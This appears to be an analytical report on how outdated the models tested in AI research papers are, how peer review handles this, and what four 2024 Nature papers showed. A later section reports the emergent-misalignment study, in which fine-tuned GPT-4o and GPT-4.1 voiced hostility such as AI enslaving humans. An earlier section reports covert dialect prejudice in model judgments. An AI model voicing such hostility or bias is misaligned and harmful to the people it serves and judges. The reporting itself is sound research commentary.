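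Some of the 62% may not have used old models. The audit counts every mention of "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5, although the app has run on many models since. The published search patterns also seem to miss the GPT-4o in "ChatGPT-4o", because they match "GPT" only at the start of a word. A study whose abstract uses only that name is therefore counted as GPT-3.5. Clinical teams that called the app simply "ChatGPT" would be the most likely to have their studies misclassified.

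The size of the difference between trials and other studies is also uncertain. After adjusting for publication date, Bin Tareaf and colleagues put it at 4.62 quarters when they compared medians. When they compared averages, it was only 1.57 quarters and was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

The two methods disagree because the model ages form two clusters, at around eight quarters for GPT-3.5 and around one quarter for GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. The median falls in whichever cluster holds more than half of the studies. Because 62% of trials tested models from discontinued families, the median model age for trials is high. If that share had been 45%, the median would have been low, although the trials as a whole would have changed only moderately.

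The dating rule also undermines evidence that might have suggested journal review was not to blame. Papers that compared several models named families about 1.1 quarters newer than the reference group did, almost exactly the same gap as for preprints. Most of these papers were probably journal articles, so review would seem not to have made their models any older. But if a new version came out while a paper was under review, the audit treats the paper as having tested that version. Comparison papers also name more models than other studies do, and the audit counts only the newest, which can make the tested models look newer than they were.

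This leaves the fairly modest finding that medical trials name older model families more often than preprints do, although the way "ChatGPT" was counted may exaggerate the difference. The audit doesn't show whether the trial researchers picked old models or started with new ones and took a long time.

### Cost, access and planning time

Cost is a plausible reason to test a weaker model. According to the first version of *Frontier Lag*, a top reasoning model can cost 10 to 100 times as much per token as a smaller or simpler model from the same company. In the revision, Gringras and Salahshoor still consider cost a likely influence but say they haven't measured its effect.

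In their data, 4,014 papers tested a model whose developer already offered a stronger one, released within 90 days of it. The median difference between the two was 12.63 points. This would fit equally well with researchers saving money, following habit or not noticing the better model. The median is also sensitive to release dates. Most of the papers involve GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and when the auditors correct GPT-4's release date by a single day, the median falls to 8.54 points.

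Gringras and Salahshoor planned a more direct test but didn't run it. It would have compared each tested model with the best model below a price limit, instead of the best at any price. If most of the gap had disappeared, cost would have become a strong explanation.

For their own project, they had planned to sort the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, but they switched to the DeepSeek model partly because it cost about 7% as much. This one documented case is weak evidence about thousands of other teams, but it shows how easily a budget can determine which model researchers use.

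There is less evidence about access to models. Researchers at a well-funded laboratory may be able to use models that a small hospital can't. Gringras and Salahshoor planned to use the type of institution where authors worked as a rough measure of access, but they lacked the data. They suggest that research funders should pay for access to the best models, but they don't estimate how much this would reduce the gap.

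The time needed to plan and run a study could explain the age of the models tested in trials. Bin Tareaf and colleagues say that a randomised trial takes one to two years from design to publication, so a team that chose a brand-new model at the start would publish when the model was four to eight quarters old. The observed median was seven quarters. But the audit didn't record how long its trials took, so this is only a match between two rough numbers. The explanation is much weaker for simple tests such as the dental exams, which don't require a year of preparation.

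The best evidence that researchers chose already outdated models comes from the papers in the largest audit that tested the oldest ones. Gringras and Salahshoor found 983 papers from 2025 and 2026 whose strongest model was GPT-3.5 or older. The median gap in these papers was 29.35 points, more than two years of progress. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, more than 21 months before the earliest of these papers, so any team that tested GPT-3.5 before GPT-4 existed must have taken at least that long to publish. Few papers take that long to get through review, even after a rejection or two.

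Some of the 983 papers may have used a newer model and called it "ChatGPT". Others may have come from unusually long projects. Most of the rest probably used GPT-3.5 when GPT-4 was already available. The researchers may have had a good reason, such as a hospital that still relied on the older model, but a faster journal would have made little difference to those papers.

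## What happened to the language-model papers that Nature published in 2024?

Between June and September 2024, *Nature* published four papers that drew general conclusions about language models from tests of fairly old ones. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) presented a way to detect answers that a model has made up in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) warned in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that models deteriorate if they learn from text that earlier models wrote. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) reported in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* that models judge people who write in African American English more harshly. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) argued in *Larger and more instructable language models become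 less reliable* that the usual ways of improving models had made their mistakes harder to predict.

| Paper | Published | Newest model tested | Model age at publication | Among the strongest models that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues | 19 June 2024 | Mistral 7B Instruct (September 2023) | 266 days | GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus |
| Shumailov and colleagues | 24 July 2024 | OPT-125m (May 2022) | about 810 days | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o |
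| Hofmann and colleagues | 28 August 2024 | GPT-4, snapshot of June 2023 | 442 days | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o |
| Zhou and colleagues | 25 September 2024 | Llama 2 (July 2023) | 435 days | o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |

These publication dates give the model age at publication but not the publication delay. Preprint dates show how old the models were when the findings first became public. Shumailov and colleagues posted a preprint in May 2023, when OPT-125m was already a year old, nearly half its age at journal publication. Hofmann and colleagues posted theirs in March 2024, when their GPT-4 snapshot was between eight and nine months old, and the journal version followed almost six months later.

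There are clues in the methods of the other two papers about when the work was done. Farquhar and colleagues used a GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshot from November 2023 to compare answers, so they were still running experiments within about seven and a half months of publication. Zhou and colleagues took some of their science questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions that appeared as a preprint in November 2023, ten months before *Nature* published their study.

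GPT-4 led Epoch AI's capabilities index until the end of February 2024, so a team that tested it before then had a frontier gap of about zero. The dialect study was probably done early enough, given the date of its preprint. But a frontier gap counts only the strongest model in a paper, so it doesn't show how much these papers relied on older or weaker models. Ten of the twelve models in the dialect study date from 2019. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-4 in one small experiment and got their main results from six weaker models.

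We have not yet found a named critic who objected to the age of the models in any of the four papers. Zhou and colleagues raised the issue themselves, and theirs is the only one of the four teams known to have followed up with examples from newer models.

### Do larger models make more mistakes that look right?

Zhou and colleagues distinguished two ways of improving a model. Developers scale a model up by giving it more weights, training text and computing power. They shape it up by training it further to follow instructions and give answers that people approve of. The team compared 32 models, ranging from OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) to snapshots of GPT-4 from March and June 2023. Ten came from OpenAI, ten from Meta's LLaMA family and twelve from BLOOM, an open family from the research project BigScience. In nine cases the team had both a raw model and its shaped-up version, so it could separate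 the effect of shaping from that of size.

The models did sums with up to 100 digits, solved anagrams, named cities near other cities, answered science questions and carried out office tasks such as reordering a list. Each question came in 15 wordings, and the models gave about 4.2 million answers in total. The team also ran two studies with people, mostly non-experts. One measured how hard people found the questions, and the other tested whether they could tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones.

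Most tests sort answers into right and wrong, but Zhou and colleagues added a third category, avoidant answers, which don't answer the question. Suppose an old model gets 30 of 100 questions right, avoids 50 and gets 20 wrong, while its successor gets 60 right, avoids five and gets 35 wrong. The successor is twice as accurate, but it also gives 15 more wrong answers. The share of failures that are wrong answers rather than avoidant ones rises from 29% (20 of 70) to 88% (35 of 40).

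In general, the larger, fine-tuned models got more questions right, but they also got more wrong, because they had largely stopped avoiding questions. GPT-4 almost never avoided one. The models didn't avoid hard questions much more often than easy ones, and they still failed on some questions that people found easy. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, although it got nearly all the easier science questions right.

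Volunteers were poor at catching the errors, except in easy sums and a wider range of anagrams. They rarely accepted wrong answers to those as correct, probably because anyone can check them quickly.

"Less reliable" therefore has a narrower meaning in the paper than in ordinary speech. The newer models were more accurate, and their answers varied less with the wording of a question. But users were less able to predict where a model would fail or notice when it had.

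The comparison also makes the early models look somewhat better than they were, because many of their avoidant answers were text that nobody could interpret as a reply to the question. Zhou and colleagues found that shaped-up models more often avoided a question by admitting that they didn't know, which the researchers count as progress, but this made up for little of the overall decline in avoidance. Part of that decline came from a drop in incoherent replies. Few users would want those back, but anyone who gets one can see at once that it isn't an answer.

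The paper claims a trend across generations of models, so each new generation is a further test. The trend was uneven even in the original data, where avoidance rose slightly with GPT-3.5 Turbo and then fell again with GPT-4. Developers could also change the choices that likely caused it. Zhou and colleagues point out that developers had usually penalised hedged answers, and suggest training models to decline questions at the right times instead.

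The paper also left out models that use external tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques, which it said "may show different dynamics". Thirteen days before the paper appeared, OpenAI had released o1-preview, which works through a problem at length before answering. This limitation therefore applied to one of the strongest models available when the paper was published.

In a separate public document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of examples from four models they "could not cover in the paper": o1-preview, the smaller o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. In these examples, the models fail at easy tasks, attempt questions that are beyond them and give different answers when the wording changes. The team calls the examples anecdotal. It ran Llama with its randomness setting at zero, as in the paper, but used the other three models through their makers' chat interfaces.

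The examples show that the newest models of 2024 still had these faults, but not whether the trend continued, because a patient tester could collect dozens of failures from a model whether it fails on half of all questions or one in a hundred.

The press release was worded more strongly than the paper. The paper's abstract states that larger and more instructable models "may have become less reliable". In the release, AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, co-author Wout Schellaert concludes that models are "becoming increasingly unreliable from a human point of view". The release also mentions o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A reader could easily think the team had measured this result in those models, when it had only collected examples from them.

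José Hernández-Orallo, another author, put the concern more precisely in Universitat Politècnica de València's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*. He described a mismatch between the tasks people expect a model to fail and the tasks it does fail. This mismatch could persist in a much more accurate model.

A proper re-test would be much less work than the original study, because Zhou and colleagues published their questions, prompts, answers and grading. Someone could put the same questions to a new model and compare it with GPT-4, but the conclusion might depend on which measure they used. A model that got 95 of 100 questions right and the other five wrong would give far fewer wrong answers than the models in the paper. It would also have the worst possible score for avoidance, because all its failures would be wrong answers.

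The trend would have reversed by the first measure and continued by the second. Which measure matters more depends on what the model is used for. Someone who asks for a recipe may accept five wrong answers in 100, while a pharmacist would want the model to decline those five questions. The 2024 examples don't show how later generations of models would do on either measure.

### Can disagreement between answers expose a made-up one?

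Software might be able to flag wrong answers that users miss. Farquhar and colleagues worked on one kind of error, which they call confabulation, where a model's answer is both wrong and arbitrary. In their example, when a model was asked repeatedly, in identical words, what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, it sometimes named the correct protein mutation and sometimes a different one.

Their method exploits this inconsistency:

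1. The software asks the model the same question ten times.
2. It groups answers that have the same meaning. Two answers go into one group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer to a question about the capital of France.
3. It calculates how widely the answers are spread over the groups. This number is the semantic entropy.

In the simplest version, the probability p of a group is its share of the answers, and the semantic entropy is −Σ p ln p, summed over the groups. For ten answers, the entropy is 0 if they all mean the same thing, 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings, and 2.30 if they all differ in meaning. A high value means the model may be guessing. The main version weights the answers by the probabilities the model assigned to them.

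This method groups answers by meaning, whereas older measures treated a change of wording as a sign of doubt. The grouping can go wrong, as it did when a model was asked when a television service had launched. Some of its answers gave the full date and others only the year, so the software counted them as different meanings and wrongly flagged the answer.

The main experiment used six models with published weights: three sizes of Llama 2, two sizes of Falcon, and Mistral 7B. The models answered questions from five sets, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, school mathematics and real Google searches. Farquhar and colleagues measured how often a method gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5 on this measure, and a perfect method would score 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 over the 30 combinations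 of model and question set, compared with 0.687 to 0.698 for the three alternatives.

The score stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across all three model families and sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters. This consistency is the paper's best reason to expect the method to work on other models. But all six models tested date from 2023 and fall well short of the strongest models of 2024.

The team used GPT-4 only in a smaller experiment, where it wrote biographies of 21 little-known people. They extracted 150 factual claims and marked each as true or false. Semantic entropy again outperformed the alternatives overall, although one of them, P(True), did slightly better once the software had discarded the most doubtful 20% of claims. In P(True), the model is given several of its own answers and estimates whether its main answer is true.

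OpenAI didn't provide GPT-4's word probabilities when the team ran the experiment, so the team had to use the simple version of the formula. By the time the paper appeared, OpenAI had made those probabilities available, as the paper notes. The earlier restriction made little difference because the simple version performed about as well as the full one.

P(True) improved as models got larger, and Farquhar and colleagues expected that it might become more competitive when used with very capable models. The ranking of the methods could therefore go out of date even if semantic entropy still works as well as before.

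A change in the kinds of mistakes models make would be more serious. The method can't detect an error that a model repeats every time, because ten identical wrong answers have a semantic entropy of zero. As Sebastian Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024), the most dangerous failures come when a system does something bad but is "confident and systematic". If newer models guess less often but make the same consistent errors, the method will catch a smaller share of their mistakes.

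The experiment already showed signs of this. The team withheld the background passages that came with some questions because the latest models answered too accurately with them for a useful study of confabulation. The 0.790 therefore comes from conditions that encouraged models to guess. This was a sensible way to study guessing, but someone who gives a model reliable documents shouldn't expect the same score.

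Three of the paper's four authors had presented the basic idea at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, in 2023, before the journal version appeared. The Decoder's *Researchers develop low-cost method to detect AI hallucinations* describes a successor from Oxford, Semantic Entropy Probes, which is meant to reduce the computation needed for detection. That computation is a real obstacle, since the original method needs ten answers to judge one. But the probes are a different method, so good results from them wouldn't show how well the original works on new models.

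A review for clinicians, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (2025), describes semantic entropy as a safety gate that hospitals can use with different models. It cites the 2024 paper for this and adds no test on a newer model. The original results are a reason to try the method in a hospital, but before relying on it, someone would have to measure how many errors it misses with the model the staff use.

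### Does dialect change what a model predicts about a speaker?

Hofmann and colleagues adapted an experiment from linguistics in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. They gave models short texts, mostly tweets, in either African American English or standard American English, without mentioning race. A prompt might read "a person who says [text] tends to be". The team compared the probabilities that the models assigned to words such as "intelligent" or "lazy" after text in each dialect.

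One set paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standard English, so that only the dialect differed. Another contained 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect, which gives less control but is closer to real life, where people who write differently often write about different things. Both sets gave broadly the same results.

The adjectives that the models linked to African American English matched the stereotypes white Americans held in the 1930s more closely than those of any later period. But when the team asked openly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive adjectives.

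The prejudice also affected the models' hypothetical decisions. The models matched speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs. In trials where a text by the defendant was the only evidence, they convicted speakers of African American English 68.7% of the time and speakers of standard English 62.1% of the time. In murder cases, they sentenced speakers of African American English to death 27.7% of the time and speakers of standard English 22.8% of the time.

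The age of the models affects these averages a good deal. The team tested four versions of OpenAI's GPT-2, two of Facebook's (now Meta's) RoBERTa, four of Google's T5, one of GPT-3.5 and one of GPT-4.

GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 all date from 2019. The conviction figures pool results from 48 combinations of model, text set and prompt, of which 36 used GPT-2 or RoBERTa and only six used GPT-4. For death sentences, 60 of the 72 combinations used models from 2019. The headline percentages therefore mostly reflect models that few people would have consulted in 2024.

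The finding also applies to models newer than those of 2019. The conviction result held for every language model the team could test, including GPT-4, the best model of 2023. The death-penalty result held for all of them except T5, whose smaller "base" version went against the pattern. The exact percentages, however, are a poor guide to GPT-4's behavior.

Hofmann and colleagues also made two claims about progress that depend more on which models come next. The first is that larger models show more hidden prejudice, even though they understand the dialect better and show less open prejudice. Judging by the number of measurements in each size group, the analysis covers 11 of the 12 models, with only one in the largest group. Adding a few large models from 2025 or 2026 could considerably strengthen the trend or eliminate it.

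The second claim is that training with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, hides racism without removing it. The direct evidence is a comparison of OpenAI's GPT-3, trained without such feedback, and GPT-3.5, trained with it. Open stereotypes became much more favourable, rising from 0.22 to 1.05 on a scale from −2 to 2. Hidden stereotypes barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But with only nine prompts per model, the comparison could have missed a modest improvement. The comparison shows that one company's feedback training in 2022 didn't solve the problem, while the paper makes a broader claim about current practice.

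The paper's explanation suggests how its finding might stop being true. Hofmann and colleagues note that common human-feedback datasets contained no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. A developer who read the paper could add some. If a later model then passed the test, it might have lost the prejudice or it might have learned to handle texts like the published ones, so a good re-test would need new texts as well as new models.

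It would also need access to word probabilities. OpenAI's restrictions already forced the team to modify some experiments for GPT-4, and a researcher would face the same difficulty with any model whose developer hides these probabilities. The researcher could instead ask the model for a verdict many times and count the answers, but a small shift in probability is much harder to detect that way.

This report has no re-test figures for a newer model, so we don't know whether the prejudice persists in the models of 2026. The GPT-4 result is a good reason to check any model that screens job applicants, though it is weak evidence of what the check would find.

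### Does training on generated text ruin a model?

Shumailov and colleagues studied what happens when each model in a series learns from text that the previous model produced. They call the result model collapse. Rare things disappear from the output first, and after enough generations it bears little resemblance to the original data.

Simple probability explains the first stage. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions a rare bird, and each generation of a model trains on 1,000 sentences that the previous one produced. The chance that none of those sentences mentions the bird is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. Once the bird has disappeared, later generations can't recover it, because they train only on their predecessor's output. Other rare things disappear in the same way until everything left is identical.

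The paper also proves a version for continuous data. If each generation fits a bell curve to a fixed number of samples from the previous curve, the curve's spread shrinks towards zero, and its expected distance from the original data grows without limit. Both proofs assume that each generation trains only on the previous generation's output.

A misprint originally obscured this assumption. The condition printed in the theory section set the share of new model output to zero, which would have left the data unchanged from one generation to the next. *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) changed the condition in March 2025, eight months after publication. It corrected the description of the theory and did not concern the model in the experiment.

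Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125m, a model Meta released in May 2022. They trained it further on a collection of Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a replacement for the whole collection, trained a fresh copy of OPT-125m on the replacement, and repeated the process. They measured the results by perplexity, which is lower when a model is better at predicting a text. Training on the real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. Models trained on generated text still learned part of the task, but their perplexity on real articles rose over the generations.

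In a second experiment, the team kept a random 10% of the original articles in each round of training, and the model deteriorated only slightly. This is probably the most important result for applying the paper to the real internet, where old human writing remains available alongside new machine-written text. The proofs cover the case where each generation of data replaces the last, but the experiment suggests that keeping even a little of the original data makes a large difference.

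OPT-125m was more than two years old at publication, older than the newest model in any of the other three papers, but its size matters more than its age. It has 125 million weights, while GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, or 1,400 times as many, so OPT-125m was already tiny by comparison when it came out. Testing a model of the same size from July 2024 would still have left open whether the result applies to models hundreds or thousands of times larger.

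Shumailov and colleagues wrote that they could easily repeat the experiments with larger models trained from scratch, but chose not to because of the carbon emissions. They added that even the small experiments had taken weeks. That is a fair reason, but it means the claim about larger models is supported only by the theory. They also started every generation from the same pre-trained model, whereas companies usually train a new large model from scratch on a vast mixture of text.

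Some later writers treat the matter as settled. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes collapse as "robust to scale" and highly sensitive to even small amounts of generated text. It cites other work for these claims and reports no experiment of its own on them. The claim about small amounts is hard to reconcile with the 2024 result, in which training data that was 90% generated did only minor damage.

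 The exact share was 90% or 91%, depending on whether the real articles replaced generated ones or came on top of them.

Language models have improved since 2024, even as machine-written text spread across the web. The top score on Epoch AI's index rose from about 130 in the summer of 2024 to about 161 in June 2026. This counts against any prediction that such text would soon stop progress, but it doesn't refute the paper's warning about using generated text indiscriminately, because developers select and filter their training data. They may have avoided collapse by doing what the paper recommends, or the danger may have been small at the proportions of generated text found on the web. To find out which, someone would have to train large models from scratch on the same human writing with different amounts of unfiltered generated text, and compare how well the models handle rare subjects.

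## What happens when referees ask authors to test newer models?

Referees could have asked for newer models in all four of the 2024 *Nature* papers, but all four still appeared with old ones. When authors add a newer model during revision, the result can change considerably. In one *Nature* paper with public referees' reports, the behaviour under study occurred about 20% of the time in the original model and about 50% in a newer one. But a referee who always insisted on the latest model could keep a paper in review for more than a year, because new models overtake the leading one faster than most authors can revise.

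### Which journals publish their referees' reports?

Some journals now publish each paper with a peer review file, which contains the referees' reports and the authors' replies. In 2018, fewer than 3% of scientific journals allowed this, according to *Publish peer reviews* (Polka et al., 2018), an appeal from two research funders and a non-profit organisation. *Nature Communications* introduced optional files in 2016 and made them compulsory in 2022, according to The Scientist's *Transparent Peer Review*.

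*Nature* itself has let authors opt in to having their referee reports published since 2020. It now publishes the reports automatically for research papers submitted since 16 June 2025 (Nature, 2025). Because the rule goes by submission date, a paper that arrived on the first day and spent nine months at the journal would not have appeared until mid-March 2026. For papers submitted earlier, including the four from 2024, readers can see the reports only if the authors agreed.

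The files also leave out failed papers, because *Nature* publishes reports only for papers it accepts, according to its publisher's *Transparent peer review (TPR) now standard for all newly submitted research papers* (2025). If a referee demands tests of a newer model and the authors give up, the public never learns of the request.

### How did one safety paper change during review?

The clearest example is *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), a study of what happens when a model learns one bad habit. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. Their 6,000 examples were requests for computer code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw, with no warning about it.

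They then asked the model eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile, including the claim that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers. Models trained on secure code didn't behave this way either, nor did models trained on the same flawed code in examples where the user had asked for flaws. The team called the effect emergent misalignment.

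The finding was public more than ten months before *Nature* published it. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted the preprint's abstract on 25 February 2025. The team submitted a paper to *Nature* on 18 April. A conference version, *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al.), appeared in the proceedings of ICML 2025, which announced its decisions 13 days after that submission. *Nature* accepted the paper on 19 November and put it online on 14 January 2026. Publication took 271 days from submission, including 215 days before acceptance.

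The paper's *Peer Review File* covers two rounds of review. One referee liked the work from the start. Another raised several objections, including that the main result came from GPT-4o alone. Every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 3% of the time or less on 48 further questions that the team had fixed in advance.

| What the referee asked for or objected to | What the authors did | What happened to the result |
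|---|---|---|
| The effect is weak outside GPT-4o | Pointed to results for GPT-4.1 and to other teams' work | Much higher rates in GPT-4.1 |
| Test more base models | Ran none, and cited another team's test of GPT-4o without safety training | Unchanged |
| Try training data from other subjects | Cited other studies, on medical and financial advice among other subjects | A broader claim, based on others' data |
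| Try lower randomness settings | Ran GPT-4o at several settings | The effect persisted, with no clear pattern |
| Add controls to an experiment with number sequences | Trained two sets of control models | No misalignment in the controls |

The referee didn't specifically ask for a newer model. Testing more base models, which their developers haven't yet trained to follow instructions, would have helped to show what causes the effect. Testing GPT-4.1 instead showed whether the effect appears strongly in any model besides GPT-4o. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, four days before the team submitted, and the referee's objection suggests that the first manuscript didn't include it, or at least not prominently.

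Testing GPT-4.1 strengthened the main finding and overturned a smaller one about which models show the effect most strongly. In the preprint's abstract, the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. In the journal version, misaligned answers are nearly absent in weaker models, occur about 20% of the time in GPT-4o and rise to about 50% in GPT-4.1. Betley and colleagues conclude that the effect is clearest in the most recent models.

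That conclusion is less certain than the finding itself. In their reply to the referee, the authors quoted results from Chua and colleagues, who had trained two models on bad medical advice. GPT-4.1 then gave misaligned answers 48% of the time, and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B did so 18% of the time. Both models came out in April 2025, so something other than release date must explain most of the difference, perhaps size or how each company trains its models.

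The late GPT-4.1 result also has less evidence behind it. It comes from three fine-tuned copies of the model, whereas the team used ten copies of GPT-4o to study the effect of answer formats. The abstract includes the 50% figure but names only GPT-4o and the Qwen model, so someone who reads only the abstract could easily credit the figure to the wrong model.

By publication, GPT-4.1 was 275 days old and GPT-4o was 611. OpenAI had released GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in the meantime. A referee could hardly have demanded tests of these, because studies like this one require fine-tuning, which OpenAI allows only on some of its models. In their second reply, written a little over seven months after the preprint, the authors described GPT-4.1 as the latest OpenAI model that outsiders could fine-tune, although GPT-5 had been on sale for weeks.

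### Can authors cite other people's tests instead?

The same referee asked whether the effect appears with training data on other subjects. The authors had already used sequences of numbers with bad associations, such as 666. By the time they replied, other researchers had read the preprint and tried much more. One group got misalignment rates of up to 40% with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports tips. It also tested models from three families, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The authors summarised this work instead of repeating it.

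In the second report, the referee objected that the results weren't in the paper itself, and that without them "the generality of the effect remains speculative". The authors replied that they had raised this with the editor, who said they could cite the other studies instead. *Nature* accepted the paper, although the referee still had "substantial reservations" after the first revision, many of them about terminology and explanation rather than models.

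A good argument for the editor's decision is that a team testing one more model may repeat its own mistakes, whereas another team brings different data and habits. Some of the cited work came from other teams, though two of the original authors also worked on the study by Chua and colleagues. The argument against the decision is that much of the cited work was in preprints. *Nature*'s referees checked the experiments in the manuscript, but readers shouldn't assume that they also checked the wider evidence.

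The long review helped here because the team had posted a preprint, so other researchers could test the finding on new models during it. If the team had kept the finding secret until January 2026, they would have had no such tests to cite.

### What does repeated updating do to a paper?

Some authors update their work several times before publication. Liévin, Hother and colleagues wrote *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* in three stages between July 2022 and September 2023, and *Patterns* published it on 1 March 2024. They say the article evolved along with the field, so it shows how updating can change a paper, whether or not referees ask for it.

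One of their tests used questions in the style of the United States medical licensing exam, with a pass mark of 60%.

| Version | Models | Method | Best score on the licensing questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | InstructGPT (OpenAI) | Prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning, with or without passages from Wikipedia | 53.1% |
| December 2022 | Codex (OpenAI) | Five worked examples in each prompt and 100 answers per question | 60.2% |
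| September 2023 | Llama 2 and other models with published weights | Five worked examples in each prompt | 62.5% |

If the team had tested only InstructGPT, the paper would have reported that a language model fails the exam. The second stage, five months later, let the team report a narrow pass instead.

But the team changed the method along with the model, so the seven-point gain doesn't measure how much better Codex was than InstructGPT. Codex did poorly without worked examples, and its scores rose as the team collected more answers to each question. A fair comparison would give both models the same prompts and the same number of attempts.

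In the third stage, Liévin and colleagues tested whether models that anyone can download had caught up with OpenAI's, and found that they had caught up only with the older ones. They also listed GPT-4's score, 86.1%, far above that of any model they had tested themselves. This last update made the paper more useful to a hospital that wants to run its own model, but it didn't add tests of the best model of 2023.

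Some parts of a study are harder to update than others. A computer can score a new model on thousands of multiple-choice questions overnight, but an expert has to read every explanation the model writes. A medical expert read 50 of InstructGPT's explanations and found at least one correct reasoning step in 70% of them and at least one incorrect step in 62%. The abstract's statement that the model "can often read, reason, and recall expert knowledge" is based on this work and applies to InstructGPT, the oldest of the main models.

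Even so, the updates added much more recent evidence. When *Patterns* published the article, Llama 2 was about seven and a half months old and InstructGPT was at least 19 months old.

### How often do authors re-test before publication?

Only three of the 40 hand-picked studies that Iacono audited clearly repeated some or all of their evaluation on a successor model. A fourth added a late test without presenting it as an update. Iacono didn't record who prompted these tests, so the audit doesn't show how many of them referees requested.

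The quickest response came from Kliem and colleagues, who studied whether ChatGPT follows guidelines for treating prolonged epileptic seizures. They had tested GPT-3.5 in 2023 and 2024. In August 2025 they added GPT-4o and GPT-5, and *Scientific Reports* published the paper on 28 August, three weeks after GPT-5 came out. They didn't ask every model each question the same number of times, which makes the comparison less exact.

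Patel and colleagues compared successive GPT models up to a GPT-5 snapshot from August 2025. By the time their paper appeared in January 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-5.2. The third case was *DevBench*, a preprint on programming. Its third version included a model only 22 days old, but the benchmark had also changed between versions, so the old and new scores aren't directly comparable.

Xiao and Wang used GPT-3.5 in 2023 and GPT-4 in 2024 to predict people's social decisions. They then checked their results with a small test on GPT-4o over three days in July 2025, about six weeks before publication.

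Even a long revision may not include a new test. Cheung and Zhang queried GPT-4o on 25 October 2024, revised their paper until November 2025 and published it in February 2026 without running the model again. Three of the 25 journal articles in the audit had either a clear re-test or a late test.

### Are such requests worth the trouble?

Testing a second model can show whether a finding applies beyond the first. This matters most when authors test one model and make a claim about a whole class of models, or when they report that AI can't do something. In both of the papers above, readers learned something from the additional models that they couldn't have worked out from the first one.

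"Test another model" can mean several things, and referees would get better answers if they said which they wanted. Testing a model from a different company, even an old one, shows whether the finding depends on how one developer trains its models. Testing a newer model from the same company shows whether the finding persists. Testing a base model can help identify the cause. The GPT-4.1 results were good evidence about whether the finding persists, but weak evidence about whether it depends on OpenAI's training, since OpenAI also made GPT-4o.

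The time and money needed to test a newer model depend almost entirely on the experiment. Putting 132 exam questions to a new model might take an afternoon. Fine-tuning several copies of a large commercial model costs more, and Betley and colleagues relied partly on computing credits from OpenAI. In a randomised trial, testing a new model could mean recruiting new patients or doctors. Iacono argues that a full rerun after every release would be costly, disruptive and often unnecessary.

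Adding models during revision can also weaken a study that was planned in advance. One reason to fix the questions, models and analysis beforehand is to stop authors from picking whatever gives the best result. If they can add models later, they can try several and report only the one that pleases the referee. If they also change the prompts or the scoring, they cannot tell what caused the new result. Betley and colleagues avoided part of this problem by asking GPT-4.1 the same questions they had asked GPT-4o.

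### How long could the requests go on?

Suppose a revision round takes 12 weeks, from the referee's request to the journal's next decision, and the lead among AI models changes every seven weeks on average. The lead then changes about 1.7 times per round (12 ÷ 7). If the authors test the leading model on the first day of the round, and the changes occur at random times, the chance that it still leads on the day of the decision is e^(−12/7), or about 18%.

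A referee who insisted on the current leading model would therefore ask again about four times in five. On average, the paper would need 5.6 rounds (1 ÷ 0.18), which would take 67 weeks. Even then, the model would probably be overtaken before publication. *Nature* took eight weeks to publish the paper by Betley and colleagues after accepting it, and a leading model has a 68% chance of losing its place in that time.

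The authors could shorten this considerably by running the new model last. If the decision comes four weeks after the test instead of 12, the chance that the model still leads is 56%, and the average falls to 1.8 rounds, or 21 weeks of revision to satisfy a single demand.

Real referees are unlikely to be this stubborn, and the calculation counts every change of lead, however small. The best score on Epoch AI's index has recently risen by about 14 points a year, or only about three points in 12 weeks. The median frontier gap in the audit by Gringras and Salahshoor was more than three times as large. The fact that a model has lost first place is therefore a poor reason to repeat an experiment, and a referee who asks for "a recent model" will usually learn nearly as much as one who asks for the best.

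### Where could editors draw the line?

The simplest rule is to let referees ask for tests of any suitable models that were available on the day the journal received the paper, but not those released later. For Betley and colleagues' paper, this would have allowed a request for GPT-4.1, released four days before submission, but not for GPT-5. An editor might prefer a cut-off a month before submission, to give authors a fair chance to test new models.

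Authors would then know how much work to expect, but the evidence would keep going out of date while the journal had the paper.

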